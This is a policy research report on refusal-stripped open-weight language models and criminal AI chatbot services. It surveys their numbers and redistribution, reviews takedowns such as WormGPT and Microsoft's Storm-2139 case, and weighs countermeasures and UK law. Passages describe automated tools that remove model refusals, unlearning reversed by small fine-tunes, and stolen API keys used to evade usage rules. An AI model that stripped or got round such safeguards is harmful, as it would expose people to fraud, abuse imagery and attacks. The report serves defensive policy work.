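No large hub is known to have purged refusal-stripped language models the way Civitai purged models of real people, so researchers have no before-and-after comparison. They have instead counted the models, traced who copies them and tested which requests the models will answer. The results give some idea of where removal would have the most effect and how easily others could undo it.

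### How many there are

The most recent survey is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. The researchers collected 17,727 candidates by searching for 55 telltale terms and checking everything published by 15 prolific accounts. GPT-5 then sorted the candidates and rejected 30 percent as false matches. The rest included 3,471 original refusal-stripped models and 8,164 compressed copies, or about 2.4 copies per original.

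These totals are approximate, because GPT-5 classified each candidate only once and nobody checked its classifications against human judgments. They also count repositories, so the same weights can be counted more than once.

Two earlier surveys found similar numbers. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) also searched for keywords. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) started with a small set of models that lacked safeguards, then used a program to find more by following the links between models and their training data.

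| | 10a Labs | Sokhansanj | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collected up to | March 2026 | September 2025 | July 2025 |
| Models found | 12,182 | 8,608 | 11,598 |
| Share that are compressed copies | 67% | 47.5% | 74.5% |
| Harmful requests answered by models without safeguards | Not tested | 80.0% | 69.3% |
| Harmful requests answered by ordinary models | Not tested | 19.2% | 23.1% |

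Lin and colleagues used the broadest definition, which included base models that had no safeguards to begin with. One of these models has almost 20 million downloads. It is a company's official release, so deleting it would be very different from deleting a stranger's altered version.

The two teams that tested models found that those without safeguards were three to four times as likely to answer requests. But these rates don't measure danger directly. Sokhansanj's 50 test requests included one for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, because he wanted to cover content that Chinese rules restrict. The results for requests such as phishing scripts are more worrying. Ordinary models answered almost none of these, while altered models answered more than 75 percent.

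The 8,608 repositories in Sokhansanj's survey had 43.1 million downloads. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a single model with its safeguards intact, had 38.4 million. Refusal-stripped models are therefore easy to find but account for a small share of downloads.

### Many makers, few repackagers

10a Labs identified at least 1,055 accounts that made refusal-stripped models and at least 1,011 that redistributed them in compressed form. Of the makers, 24 percent did both, and 61 percent published just one model. Redistribution is far more concentrated. One account published 36 percent of the compressed copies, and the top three together published 52 percent.

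About 2 percent of makers produced 31 percent of the original models, which makes output about as unequal as it was among the darknet vendors Booij and colleagues traced. But darknet markets have no close equivalent of the big redistributors, because a redistributor needs to download a model only once, while a drug dealer has to keep buying stock from a supplier who may raise the price, quit or go to prison.

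Darknet trade and the distribution of refusal-stripped models both rely on a few large sites. The main site for these models is Hugging Face. Another is a registry that lets people install a model with a single command, and it seems to matter more to people who build applications.

### More models, more applications

In late 2025 a programmer released a tool that automates the removal of refusals. According to 10a Labs, makers published about 89 original refusal-stripped models a month in the 22 months before the release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of makers grew from roughly 640 to 1,055.

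The tool accounts for only part of the increase. It produced 54 percent of the new originals in early 2026. The other 155 or so a month came from other methods or had no label, and they alone are still well above the old rate of 89 a month.

10a Labs also searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that used, recommended or defaulted to a refusal-stripped model. About 30 new ones appeared each month in mid-2024, and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, months before the tool came out but around the time the registry matured. The instructions for 43 percent of the applications mention the registry, while only 14 percent mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Thirty percent of the applications use one family of models, which the registry offers by default.

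10a Labs concludes that growth in applications depends more on how easily people can install a model than on how many models exist. The timing supports this, but AI coding assistants were also making all kinds of software easier to write in 2025, which could also explain the growth. Comparing it with the growth of ordinary AI applications would help separate the two explanations.

10a Labs classed 411 of the applications (25 percent) as explicitly malicious, meaning they were for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that depends on the lack of safeguards. It had no category for harmless applications and classed all the others as ambiguous, even though 16 percent of them process documents. Lin and colleagues had two security professionals review 229 such applications by hand. They judged most to be benign and only 14 (6 percent) to be malicious, and all 14 were for adult role-play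 or storytelling.

Neither count measures how many people use the applications. The 1,643 in the larger survey have about 11,600 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark) in total, an average of seven each, so many probably have hardly any users.

### Does deleting the original matter?

10a Labs argues that deleting an original model does little to reduce its availability, because the compressed copies remain. This is plausible for popular models, but the number of copies varies widely around the average of 2.4. One maker's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each on average. The other originals averaged fewer than two, and some may have had none. If Hugging Face deleted an original with no copies, the model would disappear from the hub until somebody uploaded it again.

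All 8,164 copies were also on Hugging Face. They keep a model available if the company deletes one repository or closes one account, but the company could delete an original and its copies together if it found them all. In Lin and colleagues' tests, a keyword search correctly sorted 74 percent of models into those with and without safeguards, and the program that followed links between models correctly sorted almost 99 percent. The program would probably do worse if Hugging Face began deleting these models, because uploaders could stop saying which model they had started from.

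Copies on other hubs are a better test of whether a model would remain available after a takedown. Lin and colleagues searched five other hubs and found 33 percent of the models in their survey on at least one. If Hugging Face had deleted all the surveyed models that day, at least that many would have remained available elsewhere. The true share was probably higher, since the researchers could not see private copies or every other website. But the other hubs could delete models too, and two told the researchers they would use the findings to improve their services.

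10a Labs also describes a real removal. After it finished collecting data, one of the three largest redistributors disappeared from Hugging Face, along with the 936 compressed copies it had published, 11 percent of the total. 10a Labs states that these "continue to persist as downstream copies", but it reports no measurements from after the removal. The 936 files were already downstream copies, so they could remain on the hub only if other accounts had posted the same files or made equivalents. That may well have happened for many of them, and someone could check by looking up each model.

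Even a full check would not show whether deleting originals works, because this account repackaged other people's models and its removal left their originals in place. 10a Labs also does not say whether Hugging Face or the owner closed the account.

### What if a hub closed the biggest accounts?

Closing a few accounts could cause real disruption because downloads are so concentrated. Sokhansanj found that 20 of 1,303 accounts received 85.8 percent of the downloads he could track, and five received 60.6 percent. If Hugging Face closed the top 20 on the same day, links to them in guides and applications would stop working, and people would have to choose among accounts they didn't recognise. UK internet providers had the most effect on piracy when they blocked dozens of sites at once, and closing many accounts together might likewise deter casual users for a while.

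It is less clear how much people rely on compressed copies. Sokhansanj attributes only 10.1 percent of downloads to them, but this estimate is probably too low because he relied on labels and counted models without one as uncompressed. It is also hard to reconcile with the largest account in his data, which received 21.5 percent of all downloads and is the largest redistributor of compressed copies in 10a Labs' survey. If the estimate were accurate, closing the big redistributors would affect few people.

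Other accounts could quickly replace any copies that were removed. Removing everything from the three largest redistributors would cut the average from 2.4 copies per original to 1.1, but the originals would remain, and anyone could compress them again. Compression is largely automated, and the third-largest redistributor has made more than 26,000 models of all kinds, so remaking 936 would be a modest job for someone with a similar setup. The largest redistributor takes public requests, and a successor could do the same to learn which models people missed most.

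Sokhansanj mentions an account that made many popular compressed models and then became much less active, apparently by choice. Its decline may be comparable to a takedown, and the supply of refusal-stripped models kept growing. But the account seems to have wound down gradually, so its users had time to find other accounts, which they would not have after a sudden purge.

Deleting the originals too would leave less to copy, but people could soon use an automated tool to make new ones from the developers' official releases. This makes refusal-stripped models harder to suppress than Civitai's models of real people, whose makers had to gather photographs and train each model.

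At most 6 percent of the third-largest redistributor's models have been stripped of their refusals, so closing its account would also remove more than 24,000 other models.

### Lawful users

Many people want these models for lawful reasons. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, describes their use in cybersecurity research and suggests that police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks. A security researcher may need attack code to test a defence, and an ordinary model may refuse to write it. Other users are tired of refusals to innocent questions or want to write adult fiction. According to 10a Labs, one commercial AI service paid for its own refusal-stripped model, which redistributors then turned into 73 further versions.

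Most of the evidence of harmful use is anecdotal. WYSU reports that someone in a chat room for Islamic State supporters claimed to have used an uncensored model to research the explosives needed to destroy a building. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended a tool that removes refusals to a user who wanted to make scam calls. Nobody can say how common such uses are, because people run the models on their own computers.

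Because people also want these models for lawful purposes, removing them is more harmful and probably less effective. A security researcher who loses a useful model has a good reason to upload it elsewhere, and would feel less shame about it than someone preserving sexual deepfake models. The programmer of one automated tool told NPR that AI without restrictions should not belong only to the powerful. He is already preparing to keep his tool available in case hubs take down the models people make with it.

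### What the hubs allow

Hugging Face does not appear to delete models solely because their refusals have been removed. WYSU counted more than 6,000 models of one common refusal-stripped type there in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker reports more than 6,500 openly labelled models in July, using a slightly wider set of labels. Lin and colleagues consider such uploads a breach of Hugging Face's content policy, but they found a warning label, which does not prevent downloads, on only 16.5 percent of the models they surveyed. They also report that the site acts on user complaints and does not search for these models itself.

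Hugging Face's content policy does require uploaders to take "appropriate steps" to minimise the risk that others use a model to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an archive of the rules as they stood in August 2026. Hugging Face may delete content or suspend accounts that break its rules. Its *Announcing our new Community Policy* emphasises consent, which matters for models of real people, but a general language model depicts nobody in particular.

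According to a press release carried by Medianet (2025), Hugging Face added the duty on uploaders to its terms after eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, raised concerns, and the company must now act whenever it learns of a breach. If the company fails to act, eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million. eSafety's *Log 200 Document Set* (2026) describes further requirements, including prompt responses to user reports and systems that deter people from using a service to share such material.

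The duty could cover many refusal-stripped models if it were enforced strictly. In Lin and colleagues' tests, models without safeguards answered 66 percent of the child abuse requests, compared with 21 percent for ordinary models. An uploader could keep the refusals on child abuse and terrorism and remove the rest, but someone who publishes a model that answers everything has done little to minimise the risk. Thousands of these models are still on the hub, which suggests that its operator does not interpret the duty this way.

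Hugging Face removed a model marketed for cyberattacks, which suggests that the site may judge models mainly by their advertised purpose. If so, an uploader can avoid removal by writing a vaguer description.

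## Do takedowns work better against services than against files?

Closing a hosted service cuts off all its customers at once, while deleting a model file does not affect people who already have a copy. Suppose 10,000 people use a harmful model, half through a website and half from a downloaded copy. Deleting the public file and closing the website on the same day would stop only the 5,000 people who used the website.

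The benefit lasts only until those customers find another service or the operator reopens. How long that takes depends partly on what the operator needs from other companies.

### What a service needs to stay open

Like a darknet vendor, the operator of a harmful AI service has to attract customers, take payments and keep supplying them. The service also needs a web address, a host, and either suitable hardware or access to another company's model. Any company supplying these could cut the service off.

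*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) studied chatbots sold to criminals for writing malicious code, phishing emails and scam websites. It found 14 such services among 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums, and most charged a monthly fee. Of the nine services the researchers managed to try, only four still worked in March 2024. Three had stopped because OpenAI retired the old models they ran on, and two because the websites hosting them had shut down.

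OpenAI's decision was routine and unrelated to crime. The three operators could presumably have switched to a newer model, so their services may not have earned enough to be worth repairing.

Suppliers don't always act when someone complains. The researchers also found 198 free criminal chatbots on two ordinary platforms for building AI applications, and reported their findings to both in late 2023. In March 2024, 150 of them (76 percent) were still available.

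Some hosts advertise that they ignore complaints. *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering* (Martin, 2026) describes one called Virtualine. In January 2026, authorities in Germany, Canada and Australia complained to it about a forum that distributed nonconsensual intimate images, among other things. Virtualine did not cut the forum off, and the FBI seized Virtualine's domain in October.

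### The closure of MrDeepFakes

The best-measured case is the closure of MrDeepFakes, a sexual deepfake site, in early May 2025. The site mainly hosted videos rather than running a model for its users, but it depended on suppliers as a model service does. WUSF's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* quotes a notice from the site's operators saying that a critical service provider had withdrawn permanently, that they had lost data and that they would not relaunch.

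A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made publishing such images a federal crime. The Act's requirements for platforms took effect only later. Nobody has confirmed that the vote prompted the provider to withdraw.

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) examines what happened on three other sites between November 2024 and September 2025. Two are pornography forums, which the paper calls Website A and Website B. The third is an anonymous message board with a section where users ask one another to find or make sexual images. The researchers treated the vote and the closure as a single event because the two came too close together to separate.

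They estimated what would have happened without that event with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other categories of pornography on the same site. Suppose 60 percent of one category's weekly posts plus 40 percent of another's closely matched the deepfake category all winter. If the mix stays at 1,000 posts a week after the event while the deepfake category rises to 1,700, the estimated effect is 700 extra posts a week.

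To check whether chance could explain a result, the researchers repeated the calculation for each unaffected category as if it had been affected. The last column below ranks the categories by the size of the gap between each one and its synthetic control after the vote, relative to the gap before. The third column shows the change relative to the category's weekly average over the whole study.

| Category | Change in weekly posts | Share of an average week | Rank |
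|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | +737 | 47% | 1 of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | +103 | 11% | 1 of 51 |
| Website B, fakes | +17 | 8% | 23 of 43 |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 | −13% | 8 of 48 |
| Message board, requests | +3,294 | 32% | 1 of 10 |

Activity rose on Website A, on the message board and in one category on Website B, but did not change significantly in Website B's other two categories. Compared with the synthetic control, Website A also gained 111 contributors a week who had not posted in the previous two months, and Website B's AI-generated category gained 11.

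The message board result is weaker than it looks, because the board would rank first out of ten by chance one time in ten. That is the strongest result ten categories can give, but it falls short of the usual standard of one in twenty. The board had also been offline from April 14 to 25, so the comparison starts just as its users were returning.

On Website A, deepfake posts began to rise above the synthetic control in mid-March, six weeks before the vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have anticipated the law, or that a British deadline on March 16 for websites to assess their illegal content contributed. When they reran the analysis with March 16 as the starting date, the estimate barely changed, at 763 extra posts a week. But the May closure can't have started a rise that began in March, and the rise might have continued without the closure.

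Better AI tools are another possible cause. They would have increased the number of deepfakes without affecting most other pornography, so a synthetic control made from other categories can't account for them. Labeling may also have changed. Website B had only recently introduced its AI-generated tag, and the researchers accept that some users may have begun avoiding the "celebrities" and "fakes" tags.

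### Did the total fall?

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure mainly moved activity to other sites. Growth on those sites alone doesn't show this, because the study did not measure how much activity MrDeepFakes lost. If a site with 1,000 posts a week closes and the others gain 700, total activity still falls by 300 posts a week.

The number of posts probably did not fall, judging by the sizes of the sites. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite 48,734 posts on MrDeepFakes over about seven years, or roughly 134 a week. Website A's estimated gain alone was more than five times that. MrDeepFakes may well have been busier than average in its last months, but it would have had to be several times busier to cancel out the other sites' gains.

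The same comparison makes it doubtful that most of the new activity came from MrDeepFakes. Only 1,880 people had posted there, by the same count, whereas Website A's 111 extra contributors a week total about 2,560 over the 23 weeks after the vote. Some of them may have been MrDeepFakes viewers who had never posted, and anyone who took a long break could be counted twice. Still, many of the newcomers probably had no connection with the closed site.

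The message board is an even less likely destination. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read 1,000 opening posts there and found that 86 percent asked for a sexual deepfake, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, co-workers and classmates. By contrast, 95 percent of the people depicted on MrDeepFakes were celebrity women.

If much of the growth would have happened anyway, the total could have been even higher with MrDeepFakes still open. The study is good evidence that the law and the closure did not stop sexual deepfakes from spreading, but it can't rule out that either one slowed the growth.

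It also counts posts rather than views, and viewing could have fallen even while posting rose. By November 2023, people had watched the videos on MrDeepFakes more than 1.5 billion times, and a large searchable collection may be harder to replace than the people who add to it. But MrDeepFakes itself launched a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum, which is a reason not to assume that viewing fell.

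### WormGPT and its successors

WormGPT was an early chatbot sold to criminals. According to Simonovich (2025), in *Cato CTRL Threat Research*, its developer built it on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021, and released it on a hacking forum in June 2023. A subscription usually cost €60 to €100 a month. On August 8, Krebs on Security (2023) identified the developer, a 23-year-old in Portugal, who claimed about 200 paying customers. The people behind WormGPT announced its closure the same day and blamed media attention.

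No police force or court is known to have acted against the service. The developer may have feared prosecution once he lost his anonymity, but he had already started blocking some criminal uses and told the interviewer he wanted to move into legitimate security work.

People kept paying after the announcement. *Malla* traced $28,325 sent to two of WormGPT's cryptocurrency addresses between July 20 and September 12. It also reports that its team had paid for access and never received it, and that other buyers made similar complaints. WormGPT's sales page was still online in June 2024.

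Competitors appeared before WormGPT closed. In the data for *Malla*, listings for criminal chatbots rose from two to twelve during July and August 2023. The WormGPT name took longer to return. Simonovich found a service using it in October 2024, more than 14 months after the closure, and another in February 2025. "WormGPT 4" went on sale around the end of September 2025, according to Red Hot Cyber, a security news site.

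These seem to have been new products under a famous name. Simonovich got the two earlier ones to reveal some of their hidden instructions and concluded that the October 2024 service ran on Mistral's open-weight Mixtral and the February 2025 service on Grok, a model hosted by xAI. Chatbots can be wrong about which model they run on, so this evidence is inconclusive. If the conclusion is right, xAI could shut down the Grok version by finding and closing the operator's account, but Mistral could not do the same to someone running a downloaded copy of Mixtral.

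WormGPT 4 was cheaper than the original, at $50 a month. Buyers could get lifetime access and the source code for $220. Someone who has the code may be able to keep using the tool after a takedown of the service.

Police and companies have since acted more directly against a criminal AI service. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals*, reports that Microsoft used a US court order in September 2026 to take down EvilTokens, which helped criminals break into accounts and search stolen inboxes for ways to commit fraud. Customers paid $1,500 to join and $500 a month after that. British police arrested two alleged operators and released them on bail. No one has yet published a count of how many customers moved to another service.

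### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for a group that sold access to other people's AI models. In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed someone using stolen API keys, which let a customer's software connect to a hosted model, to make prohibited images. Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the group used the stolen keys and its own software to produce thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities.

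Microsoft sued in a Virginia court in December 2024 and got permission to seize a website the group relied on. The four people Microsoft later named appear to live in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam, where an American court can't easily reach them. But their operation depended on American hosting companies and domain registries, some in Virginia.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reports that the case led members of the group to speculate about which of them the company had identified. Some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers online, and suspected members emailed the lawyers to blame one another. Microsoft calls this a powerful deterrent, but the messages suggest only that some members were worried, not that they gave up.

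Microsoft does not appear to have published how much abuse fell or whether the group came back. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* reports that in another operation, fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60 percent after the company seized the infrastructure of a group selling fake Microsoft accounts, but does not specify how long the drop lasted.

The seized website was only part of what the group needed. Members could keep their software, but it would not work without a valid key, and Microsoft could cancel any stolen key it found. But some members also had access to other companies' models, so those companies would have had to act too.

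### Lawsuits against "nudify" services

"Nudify" services use AI to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a nude image, often for a fee. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 of these websites. People had visited the sites more than 200 million times in the first half of that year, according to *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (Los Angeles Times, 2024).

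A little over six months later, Chiu's deputy said that 11 of the sites were "no longer in existence", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. In June 2025, the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) gave the official total as ten. By February 2026 it was 11 again. One site may have come back for a while, or the office may have changed how it counted.

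Chiu told Mantzarlis that the 11 sites had shut down "at least in California" (*San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, 2026). So some may only be blocking visitors from that state.

The lawsuit has moved slowly. Eighteen months after filing it, the city had settled with two defendants, expected default judgments against at least three others, and was still trying to serve another with the papers. One company that settled paid $100,000 and accepted a permanent ban on running such sites. A default judgment may achieve less, because an operator who ignores a court case may ignore the ruling too, unless a host or domain registry enforces it.

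Meta's June 2025 lawsuit against a Hong Kong company behind several nudify apps had a narrower aim, which was to stop the company from advertising on Facebook and Instagram. According to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, the company had placed thousands of adverts there over the previous year and had repeatedly evaded Meta's checks after Meta removed them. Meta's *Taking Action Against ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2025) also describes blocking links to nudify websites and hiding results for related searches. These measures make the apps harder for new customers to find but don't close them.

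Nobody seems to have published visitor numbers for the San Francisco sites after they closed, or for the apps after Meta sued. Those numbers would matter more than a list of which sites are still up, because booter sites often reopened within a day of a seizure but with 80 to 90 percent fewer visitors. Nudify sites could lose customers too, since many of their users are probably as casual as booter users.

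### Services that run on open weights

A takedown is most likely to last when the service depends on a model that someone else controls. An operator who has downloaded an open-weight model still has it after the website is closed, and can rent another server and start again. The operator would still have to win back customers, who may suspect a scam or a police trap.

Customers can also download a model themselves. WormGPT's developer told Krebs on Security that his chatbot was no different from any other uncensored AI, apart from the large dataset behind it. If so, his customers were paying largely for convenience, and those with a good enough computer could have used a free substitute. Closing services probably works best against people who lack the skill or hardware to run a model at home.

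## Which measures against harmful weights does the evidence favour?

Takedowns mostly stop people who give up easily, so their benefit depends on how many people it takes to cause the harm. The same measure could greatly reduce the number of sexual deepfakes teenagers make but barely change the risk that somebody uses a model to build a biological weapon.

### Harms from many users and harms from one

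Suppose 1,000 people want to use a harmful model, and 10 of them are determined. Suppression stops 90 percent of the other 990 and 10 percent of the determined group. That leaves 99 casual users and nine determined ones, so the number of users falls by 89 percent.

If everyone does the same amount of harm, total harm also falls by 89 percent. If each determined user does 100 times as much harm as a casual one, total harm falls by only half. If only the determined users could cause a disaster, and each has a 1 percent chance of doing so, the chance of at least one disaster falls from 9.6 percent to 8.6 percent.

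The harm from sexual images of real people grows mainly with the number of users. *Video Deepfake Abuse* notes that many of the people who make these images are minors with little technical skill, whom a small obstacle may well stop. The number of users matters for child abuse images too, although one person can make thousands of them. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such images and has them removed, identified 6,310 AI-generated ones in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. That is 2.8 times the 2025 rate, though the count also depends on where the charity's analysts look.

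A biological attack might need only one capable person or group. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added protections to new models in 2025, including tighter security, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. Suppression that leaves nine of ten determined people with the file does little to reduce this risk. Fraud and hacking fall in between, since a beginner can hurt a few people and a skilled group can hurt thousands.

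### Comparing the measures

No one has published results from trying most of these measures against model files, so the last column gives predictions that a hub or a researcher could check. The thresholds are rough judgements.

| Measure | Takedown finding behind it | Does the finding transfer? | Prediction, and what would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecute makers | Publicised court cases had no consistent effect on booter attacks | Partly. An arrest also leaves the maker's files in circulation | A few convictions won't reduce new uploads for more than three months. A longer fall, with hubs' rules unchanged, would refute this |
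| Warn users | Adverts coincided with a plateau in British booter attacks, but later campaigns had mixed results | Only where the download is illegal, and only before it happens | Warnings reduce first downloads in the country that gets them. The same trend in similar countries without warnings would refute this |
| Remove files from one hub | Blocking The Pirate Bay alone sent users to similar sites | Yes. One person can restore thousands of files | Most of the popular files are on another public site within a month. Finding fewer than a quarter of them would refute this |
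| Remove files from several hubs at once and share their hashes | Visits to unblocked piracy sites also fell after UK providers blocked 53 sites together | Well for adapters, badly for models that people can easily remake | Downloads of the files and their replacements fall by a third for six weeks. A return to normal within two weeks would refute this |
| Close large redistributors' accounts | Darknet trade recovered after Operation Onymous even though many dealers quit | Yes. Replacement may be faster, since a redistributor needs no stock | Other accounts replace most of the lost copies within two months. If most were still missing by then, that would refute this |
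| Cut off payments | Only 11% of one booter's PayPal customers switched to Bitcoin | To paid services and commercial hubs, but not to volunteers' archives | Paid services lose most of their sales. Steady sales after three months would refute this |
| Remove links from search results | Lawful e-book sales rose after a company had pirated copies removed from search results | Probably for newcomers, less for people who know where to look | An archive loses a larger share of its new visitors than of its returning ones. Equal falls would refute this |
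| Close hosted services | Seizing about half of all booters cut attacks by 20 to 40% for up to six weeks | Well, especially if the service runs on another company's model | Services that rent access to a model stay closed longer than those with their own copy. Equal return times would refute this |
| Spread distrust in files | The police takeover of Hansa made buyers favour highly rated vendors | Poorly. A hash exposes a fake copy of a known file | Decoy files push people towards well-known accounts without reducing downloads. A fall lasting over a month would refute this |
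| Secure unreleased weights | No developer is known to have recalled every copy of a leaked model | Directly | Public copies of the next leading model to leak survive takedown notices. Finding none a month later would refute this |
| Filter training data | Removed abilities are harder to restore than removed files | Better for complex knowledge than for simple content | A smaller share of a filtered model's derivatives are harmful. An equal share for a similar unfiltered model would refute this |
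| Make models resist tampering | Users restore what a host or developer takes away | Not yet, because the methods are immature | Outsiders undo the protection of a popular model within weeks. A model still intact after six months would refute this |

For harms that grow with the number of users, the evidence best supports removing the same files from several hubs at once. This also needs the most cooperation, because the hubs have different owners and rules. Closing hosted services is the next best option. Warnings take little enough effort to add wherever the law makes them true.

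For harms that one person can cause, the measures that act before release offer much more than anything that happens afterwards.

### What hubs and search engines can do

In a shared system, a hub that deleted a model would add the file's hash to a common list, and every other hub would check new uploads against that list. This would probably have caught many of the real-person adapters that reappeared on Hugging Face after Civitai's ban. It would be much less effective against refusal-stripped language models, because people can easily compress them again, which changes the hash.

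A shared list would also spread mistakes. If one hub wrongly deleted a model, the others would block it too, so uploaders would need a way to find out why and appeal.

*Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes milder steps that keep a model online but make it harder to use. A hub can switch off the demo that lets visitors try a model in their browser, require an account, hide the model from its popular pages, or make people give their contact details before downloading.

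Hugging Face considered some of these steps in 2022, after a researcher uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model trained on more than 130 million posts from a message board known for hate speech. The researcher had already used it to post more than 30,000 messages there. Hugging Face's chief executive at first offered to keep the model online with more disclaimers and without its demo. Staff later blocked it completely because they found no licence or access check that would ensure people used it only for research.

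Such steps can deter people who only want to try a model in a browser. But Gorwa and Veale point out that as long as anyone can download a model, somebody can build it into a tool that is easier to use. They also doubt that asking for contact details achieves much when the hub doesn't check them.

Search engines may have more influence, at least over newcomers. *Video Deepfake Abuse* cites a finding that removing links to pirated material from search results raised lawful sales by 11 to 14 percent. The effect could be weaker for models used in fraud, which have no lawful substitute.

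If a hub refuses to cooperate, governments and campaigners could put pressure on the companies that host it, sell its advertising or process its payments. Payment companies have put pressure on Civitai in this way. A hub can also weaken its own removals. In 2024 Civitai introduced a private storage feature called Vault and promised members that they would keep access to a saved model even if the site deleted it.

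Publicity can also increase demand for a model. After an artist complained about a model that imitated his style, Civitai's staff emailed him to say his complaint had made such models among the most copied and downloaded, and announced a contest for the best one. The company had an interest in mocking the complaint, so its claim may be exaggerated. Hubs can limit publicity by sharing a list of hashes, which lets them remove files without publishing their names.

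### Prevention before release

LLaMA and miqu both leaked after their developers gave outsiders the weights, so an obvious precaution is to give outsiders access through a hosted service instead.

A developer that intends to publish a model's weights can first run the model as a hosted service, watch how people misuse it, and fix problems while still controlling every copy. Hosting a model doesn't make it safe, but the developer can still change the service when people misuse it, as xAI could with its hosted model, Grok. Grok users made up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour at the peak of a wave of misuse that began in late December 2025, according to figures cited in *Video Deepfake Abuse*.

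Filtering training data means removing harmful material before the model learns from it. The best real-world evidence comes from Stable Diffusion, the open-weight image model that NovelAI built on. Stability AI trained the first versions in 2022 on web data that included pornography and some child abuse images. The company filtered out adult content for version 2.0, released that November. Users complained, and it appears to have stopped filtering for SDXL, its next major release.

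When *Video Deepfake Abuse* compared the three generations on Civitai, it found these numbers of derivatives tagged as sexual or otherwise unsuitable for work:

| Generation | Adult content filtered from training data? | Adult derivatives | Adult derivatives per 100 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | No | 37,075 | 49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | Yes | 186 | 20 |
| SDXL | Apparently not | 19,015 | 69 |

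The first generation had about 200 times as many adult derivatives as the second, but that comparison exaggerates the effect of filtering. The ratios of adult to other derivatives imply about 76,000 other derivatives of the first generation and only 930 of the second, so people had largely abandoned the filtered model for every purpose. The ratio fell by about 60 percent, which is probably a fairer measure of how filtering changed the way people used the model.

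Even that fall doesn't show that people made 60 percent fewer sexual images, because anyone who disliked version 2.0 could keep using the first versions. Most adult content also doesn't involve abuse. Filtering would probably have more effect if every competitive model had it, but users' complaints gave Stability AI a commercial reason to stop filtering. The filter's quality matters too. The developer of a popular video model said in a single sentence of its technical report that it had filtered its data, but people still adapted the model heavily for sexual content.

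Bengio and colleagues suggest that filtering may work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop a weapon, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. If so, filtering is most useful for the harms that takedowns handle worst. It is harder to apply to hacking because the knowledge used to attack software also helps programmers write and defend it.

Tamper resistance is meant to stop people from retraining a model to restore abilities its developer removed. One approach, unlearning, suppresses an ability after training, but Bengio and colleagues report that people can reverse current versions by training the model on fewer than 100 examples. One newer method for image models withstood up to 2,500 steps of retraining on sexual content, each step being a small adjustment to the weights. That might defeat a hobbyist, but a determined person could keep going or try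 something else.

Developers rarely say whether they have tested for this. *Video Deepfake Abuse* reviewed the technical reports of ten popular open-weight video models and asked every developer for more information. None had reported testing whether outsiders could retrain its model to produce sexual content.

### The law in December 2026

The UK has gone furthest in making the tools themselves illegal. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", meaning anything made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images or help create them. The definition covers programs, electronic information and services, so an adapter file or a website could qualify. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Parallel sections cover Scotland and Northern Ireland.

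A person has a defence if they didn't know what the file was and had no reason to suspect it, or if they received it without asking and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. A website that stores a user's upload does not commit the offence if it didn't know what the file was and removes it promptly once it finds out. A hub that ignored a precise and accurate report would risk losing that protection.

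The possession offence could cover copies that takedowns can't remove, because keeping the file on a private disk would be a crime. Police would probably find most of these copies only after seizing a device for another reason, so the chance of punishment may stay low. The offence is also unlikely to cover every model whose refusals have been removed, since someone who removes them for general use may not have adapted the model for the purpose the offence targets.

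The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* passed on April 29, 2026, but the offence takes effect only when ministers make regulations to bring it into force. The official statute website still listed it as not in force in late August, though that may have changed since.

Other British rules deal with sexual images of adults. Creating such an image of someone without consent, or asking someone else to, has been an offence since February 6, when the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* took effect. In October the Home Office issued guidance for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), on new offences of making or supplying "nudification" tools. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*, a law firm's summary, describes a further duty on platforms to take down intimate images within 48 hours, under which people who fail to comply can be held personally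 criminally liable.

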